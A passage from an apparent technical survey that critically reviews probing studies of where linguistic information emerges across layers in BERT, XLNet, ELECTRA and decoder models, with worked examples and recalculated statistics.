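A plateau suggests looking at where the curve rises. Kunz and Kuhlmann (2022), in *Where Does Linguistic Information Emerge in Neural Language Models?*, distinguish global measures, which compare a layer with layer 0, from local ones, which compare it with the layer just below. Both kinds can be baselined or conditional. Let A(i) be the accuracy of a probe on layer i, and A(i, j) the accuracy of a probe that receives the vectors of layers i and j joined end to end. The four measures are

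global baselined: A(i) − A(0)

global conditional: A(i, 0) − A(0)

local baselined: A(i) − A(i−1)

local conditional: A(i, i−1) − A(i−1)

The table applies them to invented accuracies for an encoder with four layers above layer 0.

| Layer i | A(i) | A(i, 0) | A(i, i−1) | Global baselined | Global conditional | Local baselined | Local conditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | | | | | | |
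| 1 | 88 | 89 | 89 | 8 | 9 | 8 | 9 |
| 2 | 91 | 92 | 92 | 11 | 12 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 92 | 93 | 93 | 12 | 13 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 89 | 94 | 93 | 9 | 14 | −3 | 1 |

The global baselined measure places the task at layer 3, the global conditional measure places it at layer 4, and both local measures place it at layer 1. A probe does worse with layer 4 alone than with layer 3 alone, but adding layer 4 to layer 3 improves its score. De Vries and colleagues found a similar pattern at some layers with their Dutch probes.

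To compare tasks with different total gains, Kunz and Kuhlmann turn the local conditional gains into shares, counting negative gains as zero. They call the result emergent information:

share of layer i = max(0, local conditional gain of layer i) / sum of these values over all layers

In the example, the gains add up to 16, so the four layers supply 56%, 25%, 12.5% and 6% of the emergent information.

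Each local baselined gain is the change in the global baselined curve from one layer to the next. The gains up to layer 4 are 8, 3, 1 and −3, which add up to 9, the global value at that layer. Both measures use the same accuracies, but the local gain is largest where the curve rises most steeply, which may not be where the curve is highest. The local conditional gains don't add up to a global curve in this way, and they can count the same information twice if it becomes hard to read at one layer and easy again at a later one. Kunz and Kuhlmann acknowledge that their shares don't account for losses. They also warn that information can bypass layers in BERT, and that strong oscillations would make all the local measures less meaningful.

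### Two pairs of tasks in seven BERT models

Kunz and Kuhlmann tested the measures on pairs of tasks with the same format and an expected order. The first pair splits part-of-speech tagging into cases where a word has its most frequent tag and cases where it has a rarer one. If "watch" is usually a noun in the data, its uses as a verb belong to the second group. Rarer tags should require more context and so appear in later layers.

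In the second pair, the probe predicts the position of a word's parent (the word that governs it) or its grandparent (the parent's parent). In "Mary sat on the old chair", the parent of "old" is "chair", one word to the right, and its grandparent is "sat", three words to the left. Information about grandparents should appear in later layers than information about parents.

The researchers used separate 12-layer BERT models for Czech, English, Finnish, German, Hebrew, Swedish and Turkish. For each language, they trained a probe with one small hidden layer on data from 1,000 sentences and averaged its accuracy over ten training runs. The table gives the layer with the highest value on each measure, averaged over the seven models.

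| Measure | Most frequent tags | Rarer tags | Parent | Grandparent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global baselined | 3.6 | 6.1 | 6.1 | 6.7 |
| Global conditional | 7.3 | 7.6 | 6.7 | 7.0 |
| Local baselined | 2.3 | 1.3 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| Local conditional | 2.1 | 1.3 | 2.1 | 2.0 |

On global baselined accuracy, rarer tags peak later than frequent ones in all seven models. On the local measures, which locate the largest gain between layers, rarer tags come earlier on average. Accuracy on rarer tags jumps as soon as the vectors contain any context, then improves slowly up to the middle layers, so its largest gain comes well before its peak. Accuracy on frequent tags is already high at layer 0, so small differences can determine where its largest gain falls.

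The global conditional averages seem to support the expected order of the tags, but this depends on Turkish, where frequent tags peak at layer 3 and rarer ones at layer 11. Without Turkish, the averages are 8.0 for frequent tags and 7.0 for rarer ones.

Shares of emergent information reflect more of the curve than the position of its peak does. The next table shows the percentage of that information that comes from the lowest layers, again averaged over the seven models.

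| Layers | Most frequent tags | Rarer tags | Parent | Grandparent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23.5 | 35.4 | 19.8 | 15.7 |
| 1 and 2 | 54.0 | 61.8 | 47.3 | 40.3 |
| 1 to 3 | 75.7 | 76.5 | 67.1 | 61.5 |

The first three of 12 layers supply about three quarters of the emergent information for both rarer and frequent tags. The earliest layers supply a larger share for rarer tags, but this difference almost disappears by layer 3 and varies between models. The share is larger for rarer tags in five models when only layer 1 is counted, in four when layers 1 and 2 are counted, and in only three when layers 1 to 3 are counted. Whether information about rarer tags appears earlier therefore depends on how many layers are counted.

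Parents are ahead of grandparents in every row of averages, as expected. The individual models again vary more, with parents ahead in four of the seven at layer 1, six at layers 1 and 2, and five at layers 1 to 3. For both pairs, the order differs between models in all three groupings of layers.

The shares also vary widely between models on the same task. For frequent tags, the first three layers supply 97% of the emergent information in the Hebrew model and 47% in the German one. Kunz and Kuhlmann do not attribute such differences to the languages, because the models also differ in their training data and some training details. They see this lack of robustness as a reason to question how general probing results are, and even how valid probing is.

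### Which measure matches a pipeline

In a conventional pipeline, a tagger's position is the point where it adds the tags, even though later components keep them. Kunz and Kuhlmann argue that local measures match this idea better, and they are right when the question is about order. A late global peak can be chance variation on a plateau, or it can come from an early analysis that keeps becoming slightly easier to read.

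But the layer with the largest local gain is not a good substitute, because it does not show how complete one analysis is when the next begins, which is what the pipeline claim is about. Layer 1 is the first to use any context, so it or the next layer is likely to bring the largest gain on any task where the answer can often be predicted from a neighboring word. Kunz and Kuhlmann themselves conclude that the most useful features are "surprisingly shallow".

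The accumulated shares are closer to the pipeline's order, with both groups of tags ahead of parents and grandparents on average in all three rows, as expected if part of speech comes before parsing. The support is modest, because Kunz and Kuhlmann designed the tasks for comparison within each pair, and choosing among 17 tags is a different problem from locating a word up to 15 positions away. The analyses also overlap. After two layers, almost half of the emergent information for the parent task has appeared, while 46% of that for the frequent tags is still missing, which would not happen if parsing began only after tagging had finished.

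The expected layer, one of the two measures from 2019, belongs with the local family because it weights each layer by how much adding it improves a probe that already has access to all lower layers. It therefore doesn't count the same information twice, apart from errors in training the probes. The mixing weights, the other measure, are closer to the global family because they tend to be larger for layers where the information is easy to read. By this argument, the expected layer is better evidence about a pipeline, although context length and small gains at late layers can distort it.

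### Small and large pieces of a parse

Comparing tasks always involves different labels and datasets. *Derivational Probing* avoids much of this problem by applying the expected layer to parts of a single parse tree. In "The film received positive reviews from critics", the link between "positive" and "reviews" lies inside the object phrase, while the links from "received" to "film" and "reviews" form the top level of the sentence. The paper considers whether BERT builds the phrases first (bottom-up), the top level first (top-down), or both at the same rate (in parallel).

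The probes were trained on 40,000 of 50,000 sentences sampled from Wikipedia. In both sizes of BERT, links inside phrases had lower expected layers than top-level links, which is the bottom-up order. In two sizes of GPT-2, which processes text only from left to right, the two kinds of link had similar expected layers.

The bottom-up order fits a pipeline within syntax, but the distance between linked words could also contribute to it. Links inside a phrase often join neighboring words, while those from the main verb may cross a whole phrase. Slobodkin and colleagues found that the expected layer for dependencies rises with this distance, and *Derivational Probing* does not compare links of equal length.

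They also tested whether the timing matters for BERT's predictions. They generated 1,000 pairs of sentences, such as "The senators behind the brilliant architect avoid spicy dishes" and the same sentence with "avoids". To score a sentence, they hid each token in turn, recorded the probability BERT gave the correct token, and combined these probabilities. BERT-base preferred the grammatical sentence in 984 pairs and BERT-large in 983.

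The researchers then compared the expected layers in the successes and the failures. In BERT-base, the top-level links tended to form earlier in the failures than in the successes, while in BERT-large they tended to form later. They interpret this to mean that there is a best range of layers for connecting the verb to its subject, and that connecting them too early or too late leads to errors.

This evidence is thin because it rests on 16 failures in one model and 17 in the other, and the two models show opposite patterns. The error bars cover variation between five training runs of the probes, not the uncertainty from having so few failures. The sentences also come from templates, so the failures may not be independent. For example, the failure shown for BERT-base is "The consultants behind the architects avoid spicy dishes", and the one shown for BERT-large is the same except that "senators"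 replaces "consultants".

In both sentences, the two nouns before the verb are plural. Even if BERT had mistakenly linked the verb to "architects", it should still have preferred "avoid", so a wrong link does not readily explain the error. The unusual timing could be a side effect of whatever made these sentences difficult. To test whether timing itself causes agreement errors, researchers would have to change when the link forms and see whether BERT's choice of verb also changes.

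## Statistical tests of the order, and a probe over token positions

Most claims about the order of tasks in BERT began with someone looking at a table or a plot. Niu and colleagues instead calculated how closely the published numbers follow a pipeline. They retested the results of two 2019 papers, one by Tenney and colleagues and the other by Jawahar, Sagot and Seddah. The second paper, *What does BERT learn about the structure of language?*, makes a coarser claim about BERT-base, that surface information is in the bottom layers, syntax in the middle and meaning at the top.

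### Ten properties of whole sentences

Jawahar and colleagues used ten tasks from SentEval, a toolkit for testing sentence vectors. Each task is to predict a property of the whole sentence. The probe receives only the vector for the marker that BERT places at the start of every input. Attention can pass information from all the words to this marker, so its vector can serve as a summary. The researchers trained a separate classifier on each of the 12 layers. The last column of the table lists the layers whose accuracy is within one percentage point of the best.

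| Task | Group | What the probe predicts | Best layer | Accuracy | Layers within one point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence length | surface | number of words | 3 | 96.2 | 2–3 |
| Word content | surface | which target word the sentence contains | 4 | 69.8 | 4–5 |
| Tree depth | syntactic | depth of the parse tree | 6 | 41.3 | 2, 5, 6 |
| Top constituents | syntactic | sequence of the topmost phrases | 7 | 84.1 | 6–9 |
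| Bigram shift | syntactic | whether two neighboring words have swapped places | 9 | 87.0 | 9–12 |
| Tense | semantic | tense of the main verb | 9 | 90.0 | 5–12 |
| Subject number | semantic | singular or plural subject | 6 | 88.1 | 6–10 |
| Object number | semantic | singular or plural object | 7 | 82.2 | 4–9 |
| Odd word out | semantic | whether a random word has replaced a noun or verb | 12 | 65.2 | 11–12 |
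| Coordination inversion | semantic | whether two joined clauses have swapped places | 9 | 78.7 | 9–10 |

The two surface tasks clearly peak at lower layers than the others. The best layers for the syntactic and semantic tasks overlap, and some are close to arbitrary. For example, accuracy on tense stays between 89.5% and 90.0% from layer 5 to layer 12, and with 10,000 test sentences, each of these scores has a sampling error of about 0.3 points.

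Jawahar and colleagues also probed a copy of BERT with random weights. At layer 12, the probe predicted sentence length 21 points better from the untrained copy than from the trained model. They suggest that training makes BERT store more complex information in place of such simple features.

In another experiment, they found some syntax below the middle layers. They represented short phrases by the vectors of their first and last tokens, sorted the phrases into ten clusters, and measured how well the clusters matched phrase types. On a scale from 0 to 1, the match was 0.38 at layer 1 and 0.19 at layer 12. But a trained probe might still find the phrase type in higher layers.

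They also tested whether a probe could predict if a hidden verb was singular or plural. The best layer was 8 when no noun of the opposite number stood between the subject and the verb, and 9 when three or four did. It moved by only one layer even though the average distance between subject and verb rose from 1.5 words to more than 10.

### Counting the pairs in the right order

Niu and colleagues ranked the surface tasks 1, the syntactic tasks 2 and the semantic tasks 3. They then compared these ranks with the best layers, using a rank correlation called Kendall's tau. It considers every pair of tasks and counts how many are in the expected order (C) and how many are in the opposite order (D). The version that reproduces their values is

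τ = (C − D) / √(G × T),

where G is the number of pairs from different groups and T is the number of pairs with different best layers. For all ten tasks, this gives

τ = (24 − 3) / √(31 × 40) = 0.596.

The two surface tasks account for 16 of the 24 correctly ordered pairs. Without them, the result is

τ = (8 − 3) / √(15 × 23) = 0.269.

This is weak evidence that syntax comes before semantics. Of the 56 ways to label three of the eight remaining tasks as syntactic, 20 would give a correlation at least as high. But the test had little chance of detecting a real order, because only the two labelings with the highest correlations would pass the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance.

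Niu and colleagues also assigned each task a different layer, choosing the assignment with the highest product of accuracies. Tau then fell to 0.455 for all ten tasks and to 0.049 without the surface tasks. Part of the drop comes from tense, which moved from layer 9 to layer 5, below all three syntactic tasks, with a loss of half a point of accuracy. With a separate layer for each task, even a perfect order has a tau of only 0.83 with the surface tasks and 0.73 without them, because tau is lower when tasks in the same group have different layers.

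The task labels are a more serious problem. One of the paper's reviewers doubted that "semantic" was the right word for tense, subject number and object number, which are arguably matters of grammar, and Niu and colleagues agreed. If these three tasks count as syntactic, no pair is in the wrong order, and tau without the surface tasks rises from 0.269 to 0.60.

The subject-number data also contain errors. *Exploring the Role of BERT Token Representations to Explain Sentence Probing Results* (Mohebbi, Modarressi and Pilehvar, 2021) found that the dataset marks many singular subjects, such as "Zeus" and "Jess", as plural. Dropping this task and keeping the original labels for the others raises tau to 0.49.

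Neither correction establishes a pipeline. The new labels leave only two semantic tasks, and 3 of the 28 possible pairs of the eight tasks would do equally well. The corrections do show that the low value of 0.269 depends heavily on a few doubtful labels.

Grouping the tasks by whether they use altered sentences fits the results about as well. The three that do (bigram shift, odd word out and coordination inversion) all peak at layer 9 or higher. The only other task to peak that high is tense, whose curve is almost flat. Noticing an unexpected word resembles BERT's training task of predicting hidden words, which could explain why the altered-sentence tasks do best in high layers whether they involve grammar or meaning.

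### Eight tasks in BERT-large

Niu and colleagues numbered the eight tasks in Tenney and colleagues' results from 1 to 8: part of speech, constituents, dependencies, entities, semantic roles, coreference, proto-roles and relation classification. They calculated Pearson's correlation (r) between these numbers and each of three summaries of the published results. The p-value is the probability of a correlation at least as strong as the one observed if the two quantities were unrelated.

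| Summary of each task | r | p |
|---|---|---|
| Center of gravity of the mixing weights | 0.319 | 0.44 |
| Expected layer | 0.933 | 0.0005 |
| Concentration of the differential scores (K) | −0.869 | 0.005 |

The strongest of the three correlations supports the pipeline. The correlation for the center of gravity is weak, perhaps partly because proto-roles and relation classification have nearly uniform weights, though they should have the highest centers under the order being tested.

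Niu and colleagues nevertheless consider the evidence inconclusive because of the third correlation. Tasks later in the order have more evenly spread differential scores, and an even spread is enough to move the expected layer toward the middle of the network. Suppose that in a 24-layer model, a share q of a task's gain arrives at layer 1 and the rest arrives in equal parts at all 24 layers. The even part has an average layer of 12.5, so

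expected layer = q × 1 + (1 − q) × 12.5.

| Share arriving at layer 1 (q) | Expected layer |
|---|---|
| 80% | 3.3 |
| 50% | 6.75 |
| 20% | 10.2 |

The three tasks have clearly different expected layers, but each improves most at layer 1 and continues to improve up to layer 24, so their improvements overlap. Niu and colleagues propose that BERT could work this way, with surface, syntactic and semantic information running in parallel through all the layers and the semantic information spread more evenly. In the published plots, the largest differential score falls within the first four layers for all eight tasks, and at layer 1 for six of them.

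This is a good argument against separate stages, but it doesn't make the expected layer "uninterpretable", as Niu and colleagues call it. In the example, context solves a larger share of the first task's cases than of the others' at every layer below the top. That is a real difference in timing, which is all that ordering the tasks by their averages is meant to show.

### Layer numbers as ranks

Niu and colleagues separately object that the expected layer averages layer numbers. They call this a statistical fallacy because layer numbers are only ranks, and the steps between them may be unequal.

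The objection matters for some pairs of tasks. Suppose task A receives its whole gain at layer 5, while task B receives half at layer 2 and half at layer 7. Their expected layers are 5 and 4.5, so B seems earlier. Measuring depth by how much the layers change the vectors could instead put layers 2, 5 and 7 at depths 2, 5 and 10. Task A would stay at 5, but B would move to 6, so A would seem earlier.

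Other pairs keep their order however one spaces the layers. The formula based on the gain still to come extends to any spacing:

expected depth = sum over k from 0 to L−1 of (distance from layer k to layer k+1) × (share of the gain still to come after layer k).

If task C receives half its gain at layer 2 and half at layer 5, the share of its gain still to come is never larger than task A's. Its expected depth is therefore lower than A's, whatever the distances between layers. Researchers could settle the matter for each pair of BERT tasks by comparing their cumulative curves, since the order of a pair is open to the rank objection only if the curves cross.

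Niu and colleagues did not have the scores for such a comparison, because the 2019 paper shows them only as histograms without labeled values. They instead ranked the bars by height and calculated Kendall's tau between each task's ranks and the layer numbers. A tau of 1 means each layer adds less than the one below it, and −1 means each adds more.

| Task | Kendall's tau with depth |
|---|---|
| Part of speech | 0.659 |
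| Constituents | 0.413 |
| Dependencies | 0.493 |
| Entities | 0.377 |
| Semantic roles | 0.333 |
| Coreference | 0.428 |
| Proto-roles | 0.370 |
| Relation classification | 0.261 |

All the values are positive, so even for coreference the gains tend to shrink in higher layers. The values tend to fall in the order of the pipeline, with r = −0.793. Niu and colleagues point out that this correlation is weaker than the one for concentration, −0.869. With eight tasks, the comparison means little, since a rough 95% interval for a correlation of −0.869 runs from −0.98 to −0.42. Pearson's r also treats pipeline positions 1 to 8 as evenly spaced, an assumption that Niu and colleagues reject for layers.

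Counting how many pairs of tasks are in pipeline order avoids that assumption. Of the 28 pairs in the table, 23 are in order, and a random order would do at least as well only 1.6% of the time. But many of the correct pairs involve proto-roles or relation classification, which are not steps of the traditional pipeline. Among the other six tasks, 11 of 15 pairs are in order, and a random order would do at least as well about 14% of the time.

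These counts still cannot distinguish a late task from one spread evenly across the layers. If a task's gains fluctuate irregularly around a constant level, its value is near zero, so it ranks as "deep" even though its gains are not concentrated in any particular layers.

### How GridLoc works

Niu and colleagues built GridLoc, a probe that can weight tokens and layers differently for each sentence, to look beyond dataset averages. It works in four steps.

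1. For each layer of BERT, a small recurrent network takes in the vectors of the whole sentence and gives each token a weight. The weights within a layer sum to one.
2. The probe uses these weights to combine each layer's token vectors into one vector.
3. It computes a weight for each layer from these combined vectors and uses the weights to merge the layers into a single vector.
4. A classifier predicts the label from the merged vector.

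A token's contribution at a given layer is its token weight at that layer multiplied by the layer's weight. If "sat" receives 0.8 of the token weight at layer 5, and layer 5 receives 0.25 of the layer weight, then "sat" at layer 5 contributes 0.2 of the total.

Niu and colleagues trained GridLoc on BERT-base for the same ten SentEval tasks. They ran each experiment with 20 random seeds, which set the probe's starting values, and recorded the weights after each of 30 epochs (passes through the training data), giving 600 records per task. The correlation between the layer with the most weight and the order of the three-step pipeline was 0.503 for all tasks and 0.134 without the surface tasks.

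They describe this test as more robust than the earlier one because it has 600 data points per task. But the points come in groups of 30, each from a single training run, and in the run they show, the weights didn't settle until about epoch 15. Repeated training reduces the uncertainty about each task's layer, but it doesn't add new tasks or correct the doubtful labels of the existing ten.

The preferred layer also varied between sentences, with a standard deviation of 2.36 layers for tense, 1.95 for bigram shift and 0.58 for tree depth. The standard deviation was at least one layer in six of the ten tasks, although the paper's text says all but two. It also depended on the random seed. For bigram shift, it was 2.16 layers with one seed and 0.78 with another.

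Layers 5 to 12 predict tense almost equally well, so the probe loses little by choosing any of them, and small differences in the sentence or the starting values can decide the choice. This is a simpler explanation of the variation for tense than that BERT processes different sentences at different layers.

### Which tokens carry the information

The token weights were much more stable than the layer weights. In nine of the ten tasks, GridLoc usually focused on the same token at every layer, and the choice made linguistic sense. Mohebbi and colleagues had found similar patterns a year earlier with a different method. They averaged the vectors of all tokens except the opening marker, trained a classifier on the average, and calculated a score for each token:

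score of token i = g · h(i)

Here h(i) is the token's vector and g is the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the average would most increase the probability of the correct label. If g is (2, −1), a token with the vector (3, 1) scores 5 and a token with the vector (1, 2) scores 0.

| Task | Tokens with high GridLoc weights | Tokens with high gradient scores |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence length | opening marker | full stop and closing marker, in high layers |
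| Tense | verb or its ending | verb endings such as -ed and -s |
| Object number | object noun or its ending | "a", "an" and the ending -s |
| Bigram shift | the swapped words | the swapped words |
| Coordination inversion | the conjunction | "and" and "but" |

The disagreement about sentence length is partly a matter of design, since Mohebbi and colleagues left the opening marker out of their average.

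They also studied the altered sentences without a classifier, by comparing each token's vector in the original sentence with its vector in the altered one. Swapping two words changed mainly the vectors of those two words. Swapping two clauses changed the vector of the conjunction and hardly affected the rest. In both cases, the size of the change across the layers followed the same trend as the probe's accuracy.

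This affects how to read the best layers that Jawahar and colleagues reported. If the evidence of a swap is in the vectors of the swapped words, a probe on the opening marker can detect the swap only after attention has moved that evidence to the marker. At layer 3, accuracy on bigram shift was 84% with averaged vectors and 65% with the marker. By then the averaged vectors had made 79% of their total improvement over layer 1, compared with 40% for the marker. The marker's late peak therefore partly reflects how many layers the information takes to reach it.

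With averaged vectors, accuracy (rounded to the nearest percentage point) peaks at layer 4 for tense, layer 5 for object number, layer 7 for bigram shift and layer 9 for coordination inversion. Tense and object number, which are supposedly semantic tasks, peak before bigram shift, a syntactic one, as one would expect if tense and number are really grammatical.

The similar results for tokens make GridLoc's token weights more credible, but they don't validate its layer weights. Niu and colleagues argue that attention weights like those GridLoc learns are generally a good indicator of which features matter. They cite Serrano and Smith's *Is Attention Interpretable?* (2019), but Mohebbi and colleagues cite the same paper as a reason to avoid raw attention weights. Niu and colleagues also say that attention avoids overfitting because it is not the target of training. But GridLoc learns its attention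 weights from the training data, as the 2019 BERT probes learned their mixing weights, so its weights can overfit too.

### The exception of tree depth

Tree depth was the only task in which GridLoc focused on different tokens at different layers. Niu and colleagues found the layer at which each token received the most attention and averaged these layers by part of speech. The average was 3.19 for prepositions, 5.03 for verbs, 6.68 for pronouns, 7.18 for punctuation and 7.33 for nouns.

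They conclude that the probe could not simply have learned this distinction from the tree-depth labels, which do not specify parts of speech. They also conclude that the pattern contradicts a neat pipeline, because different parts of speech belong to the same pipeline step but occupy different layers.

The second conclusion is too strong. The averages show where a tree-depth probe attends to prepositions and nouns, which may not be where BERT identifies their part of speech. A probe can recognize words like "of" and "to" from their layer 0 vectors alone. It might attend to them in low layers because they often introduce a phrase, and counting phrases helps estimate depth. The differences are also moderate. The strongest correlation between part of speech and preferred layer, for punctuation against prepositions, is 0.483, so this distinction explains less than a quarter of the variation in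 layer. The tiny p-value is mostly due to the tens of thousands of tokens in the test.

### Function words in the early layers

Gerald Penn, one of the critics who wrote the 2022 paper, has since reported evidence for a rough order in *Some Tokens Behave like Magnets* (Liu, Srinivasan and Penn, 2026). The study finds its layer pattern without a probe. For each token in a text, the researchers tested whether vectors pointing in a similar direction to its own tend to be longer or shorter than the rest. They call the token an attracting magnet if the similar vectors tend to be longer, and a repelling magnet if they tend to be shorter. In the early layers of BERT and four other models, the repelling magnets were mostly function words such as "the" and "was".

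They then fine-tuned BERT for part-of-speech tagging and for sentiment classification, and replaced the vectors of strong magnets with zeros. The table shows the accuracy in percent, next to the accuracy after removing an equal number of random tokens. Without removal, the models scored 91.5 on tagging and 94.9 on sentiment.

| Removed vectors | Tagging, magnets | Tagging, random | Sentiment, magnets | Sentiment, random |
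|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repelling, layer 1 | 6.8 | 74.0 | 61.1 | 77.9 |
| Attracting, layer 12 | 90.2 | 92.9 | 69.6 | 90.4 |

Removing tokens at early layers hurts tagging far more than sentiment classification, and removing them at late layers does the reverse. Removing random tokens at layer 12 gives a higher tagging score than removing nothing, which is unexplained. The drop in sentiment scores from late removal could also have a trivial cause. BERT classifiers normally predict a sentence's label from the opening [CLS] token, so if that token was among those removed, the classifier would have lost its input.

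The experiment changes the network and measures the effect, which neither the 2019 measures nor GridLoc can do. But it compares only tagging and sentiment, and sentiment was never a step in the traditional pipeline. The order of parsing, entities, semantic roles and coreference, where the results of the statistical tests were least certain, remains untested by this method.

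## Whether the order holds in other models

A finding about BERT can carry over to another model in three ways. The tasks can come in the same order, at the same relative depth, or at the same layer numbers. The invented expected layers below show how a finding can carry over in one way but not another.

| Model | Number of layers | Dependencies | Coreference | What matches model A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
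| A | 12 | 4 | 8 | |
| B | 24 | 8 | 16 | order and relative depth |
| C | 24 | 4 | 8 | order and layer numbers |
| D | 24 | 18 | 20 | order only |

The pipeline claim holds in another model if the order is the same, even if the depths differ. Depth is less predictable than order, even between the two sizes of BERT. Their mixing weights match in relative depth, but their expected layers in *Derivational Probing* come closer to matching in absolute layer number.

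### BERT, XLNet and ELECTRA

Fayyaz and colleagues compared BERT-base with two models of the same size but different training tasks. XLNet predicts the words of a text one at a time in a random order, using only the words already revealed. ELECTRA receives a text in which a second network has replaced some words, and decides whether each token is the original. All three models have 12 layers, so the comparison can't separate relative depth from layer number.

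The researchers trained a separate probe on each layer and scored it by description length, a method that Voita and Titov proposed in 2020. Imagine that a sender knows the correct labels and a receiver has only the model's vectors. The sender transmits a small first batch of labels with a plain code, which costs log₂ K bits per label when there are K possible labels. Both sides then train the same probe on that batch. Each label in the next batch costs −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability that the probe gives to the correct label. They retrain the probe on everything sent so far and continue until all N labels have arrived. The description length is the total number of bits, and the score is

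compression = N × log₂ K / description length.

Suppose we send eight labels, each with four possible values, so the plain code takes 2 bits per label and 16 bits in all. The first two labels take 4 bits. If the probe then gives the correct label a probability of 0.5 on the next two, they take 2 bits. If it reaches 0.71 on the last four, they take half a bit each, or 2 bits. The total is 8 bits, so compression is 16/8 = 2. At another layer, the probe might still give the correct label a probability of only 0.25 on the second batch and reach 0.71 on the last four. The total would then be 4 + 4 + 2 = 10 bits and compression would be 1.6, even though both probes end up equally accurate. Compression therefore depends on how quickly a probe learns to predict the labels as well as on how accurate it becomes.

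Compression scores are comparable between layers and between models, but not between tasks. BERT's best compression is 15.25 for dependencies and 4.58 for coreference. The lower score doesn't mean that BERT encodes coreference worse, because a coreference label has only two possible values and takes 1 bit before compression, whereas a dependency label takes 5.6 bits. At the best layers, these fall to 0.22 bits per coreference label and 0.37 bits per dependency label.

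### Which part of the order the three models share

Fayyaz and colleagues tested dependencies, entities, semantic roles, coreference and relation classification. They left out part of speech and constituents, so their results can't show whether the other models also begin with part of speech.

They published the description length D(ℓ) for every layer ℓ, which makes it possible to calculate something close to an expected layer. If P is the layer with the shortest description length, the average layer at which the savings arrive is

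average layer = sum over ℓ from 1 to P of ℓ × ( D(ℓ−1) − D(ℓ) ) / ( D(0) − D(P) ).

The table gives each task's best layer, with this average in brackets.

| Task | BERT | XLNet | ELECTRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependencies | 8 (2.4) | 6 (1.5) | 8 (2.6) |
| Entities | 9 (2.6) | 4 (1.7) | 6 (2.0) |
| Semantic roles | 7 (2.6) | 4 (1.4) | 7 (2.3) |
| Coreference | 9 (4.3) | 9 (2.3) | 10 (4.9) |
| Relation classification | 9 (3.5) | 10 (2.7) | 8 (3.8) |

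Coreference has a higher average layer than dependencies, entities and semantic roles in all three models, even though the models were trained on different tasks. The gap between coreference and the next highest of these is 1.7 layers in BERT, 2.3 layers in ELECTRA and more than half a layer in XLNet.

The order of the other three pipeline tasks does not hold in other models. Even in BERT, their averages are so close together that they hardly count as an order. In XLNet, semantic roles come slightly before dependencies. In ELECTRA, entities come first and dependencies last, though the pipeline predicts dependencies before entities. Ranking the tasks by their best layer doesn't give the expected order either, since semantic roles peak at a lower layer than dependencies in all three models.

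Coreference comes last in all three models, and distance could explain this more easily than the rest of the order. Coreference often links words that are far apart, and Slobodkin and colleagues found that its expected layer in BERT-base rises with context length. Fayyaz and colleagues did not sort their examples by length, so the shared result could arise because each model gathers information from further away at each layer, even if the models don't share a pipeline.

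### Earlier in XLNet, longer in ELECTRA

The depth of each task differs clearly between the models. By layer 4, XLNet has made 99% of its total savings on dependencies and 95% on coreference. The figures are 87% and 59% for BERT, and 76% and 44% for ELECTRA. This agrees with Fayyaz and colleagues' main conclusion that XLNet holds linguistic information in lower layers than BERT, and ELECTRA in higher ones.

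They summarize the difference with a center of gravity that weights each layer by its compression instead of its mixing weight. This avoids the problem of vector length, which had probably misled Toshniwal and colleagues when they concluded from mixing weights that XLNet relies heavily on layer 0 for coreference. XLNet's compression for that task is lowest at layer 0.

But the new center of gravity stays close to 6, the value for equal weights, because even layer 0 compresses the labels considerably and so no layer has a weight near zero. The 15 centers calculated from the published scores all lie between 5.98 and 6.82. XLNet's centers are lower than BERT's on every task. ELECTRA's are higher than BERT's on four of the five tasks, but the difference is only 0.03 layers for semantic roles and relation classification, and ELECTRA's center for entities is lower. The claim that ELECTRA's information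 lies deeper therefore rests mainly on dependencies and coreference.

For some tasks, ELECTRA looks "deeper" than BERT because it keeps information into later layers, not because it acquires it later. Its savings on semantic roles come slightly earlier than BERT's on average, yet at layer 12 its compression is 12.5, compared with 11.5 for BERT and 8.4 for XLNet. On coreference, however, ELECTRA does gain more in the later layers. Its compression rises from 4.56 to 5.88 between layers 7 and 10, while BERT's rises only from 4.14 to 4.49. ELECTRA also has a higher overall F1 on coreference (92.9 against 91.2), so its higher layers may be solving examples that BERT never solves.

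Fayyaz and colleagues suggest that the training task explains these differences. BERT and XLNet must predict particular words at the top of the network, so their upper layers may lose information about context, whereas ELECTRA needs that information through to its final output. This is plausible, but XLNet also has a different architecture, so three models are too few to tell which difference matters.

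A separate experiment makes the depth difference more credible. The researchers trained classifiers on each layer's averaged vectors to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. As with the linguistic probes, the most useful layers were low in XLNet, in the middle in BERT and high in ELECTRA.

They then fine-tuned the models on this inference task and repeated the probing. The top layers lost linguistic information, most of all in XLNet, where compression for dependencies at layer 12 fell from 7.3 to 3.1, below the 5.0 at layer 0. Of the four pipeline tasks, coreference still peaked at the highest layer in XLNet and ELECTRA, and tied with entities for the highest in BERT. Fine-tuning changed how far up the layers the information persisted more than it changed the order in which the information appeared.

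### New copies of the same model

Fayyaz and colleagues probed only one released copy of each model, so some of the differences in their table could come from the random starting values of a single training run.

Researchers could test the order directly on the MultiBERTs, 25 BERT-base models trained by the same procedure with different random seeds. They could calculate each task's expected layer in each model and count how often two tasks change places. Suppose the expected layers of two tasks are 0.3 layers apart on average, and each varies independently between models with a standard deviation of 0.5 layers. Their order would then reverse in about a third of the models. With the same variation, two tasks that are two layers apart on average would almost never reverse. The order of dependencies and coreference could easily be stable across models even if the order of dependencies and entities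 is not.

In Kunz and Kuhlmann's seven BERT models, the order of the paired tasks changed from model to model. But each model was trained on a different language and different data, so the results don't establish whether the order depends on the model itself.

A separate question is when a model learns each kind of information during training. Müller-Eberstein, van der Goot and colleagues (2023) followed nine tasks covering syntax, semantics and reasoning over the course of training. The order in which a model learns these tasks does not support the pipeline claim, which is about their order across layers. A model could learn syntax thousands of steps before coreference and still encode both in the same layers.

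### Models that read from left to right

Most current language models are decoders, which are trained to predict the next token. In a decoder, each token's vector can include information only from that token and the ones before it. In "Washington announced new sanctions", the words that help interpret "Washington" come after it, so BERT's vector for "Washington" can include information from them, but a decoder's can't at any layer. Links between two words are less affected, because the later word's vector can include information about the earlier one.

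A decoder sees only the words to the left, which can change the order of tasks even if it uses those words in the same way as BERT. Suppose context lets BERT solve ten entity examples, six from words on the left at layer 2 and four from words on the right at layer 10. The expected layer is (6 × 2 + 4 × 10) / 10 = 5.2. A decoder that uses the left context in the same way solves only the first six, so the other four drop out of the average and its expected layer is 2.

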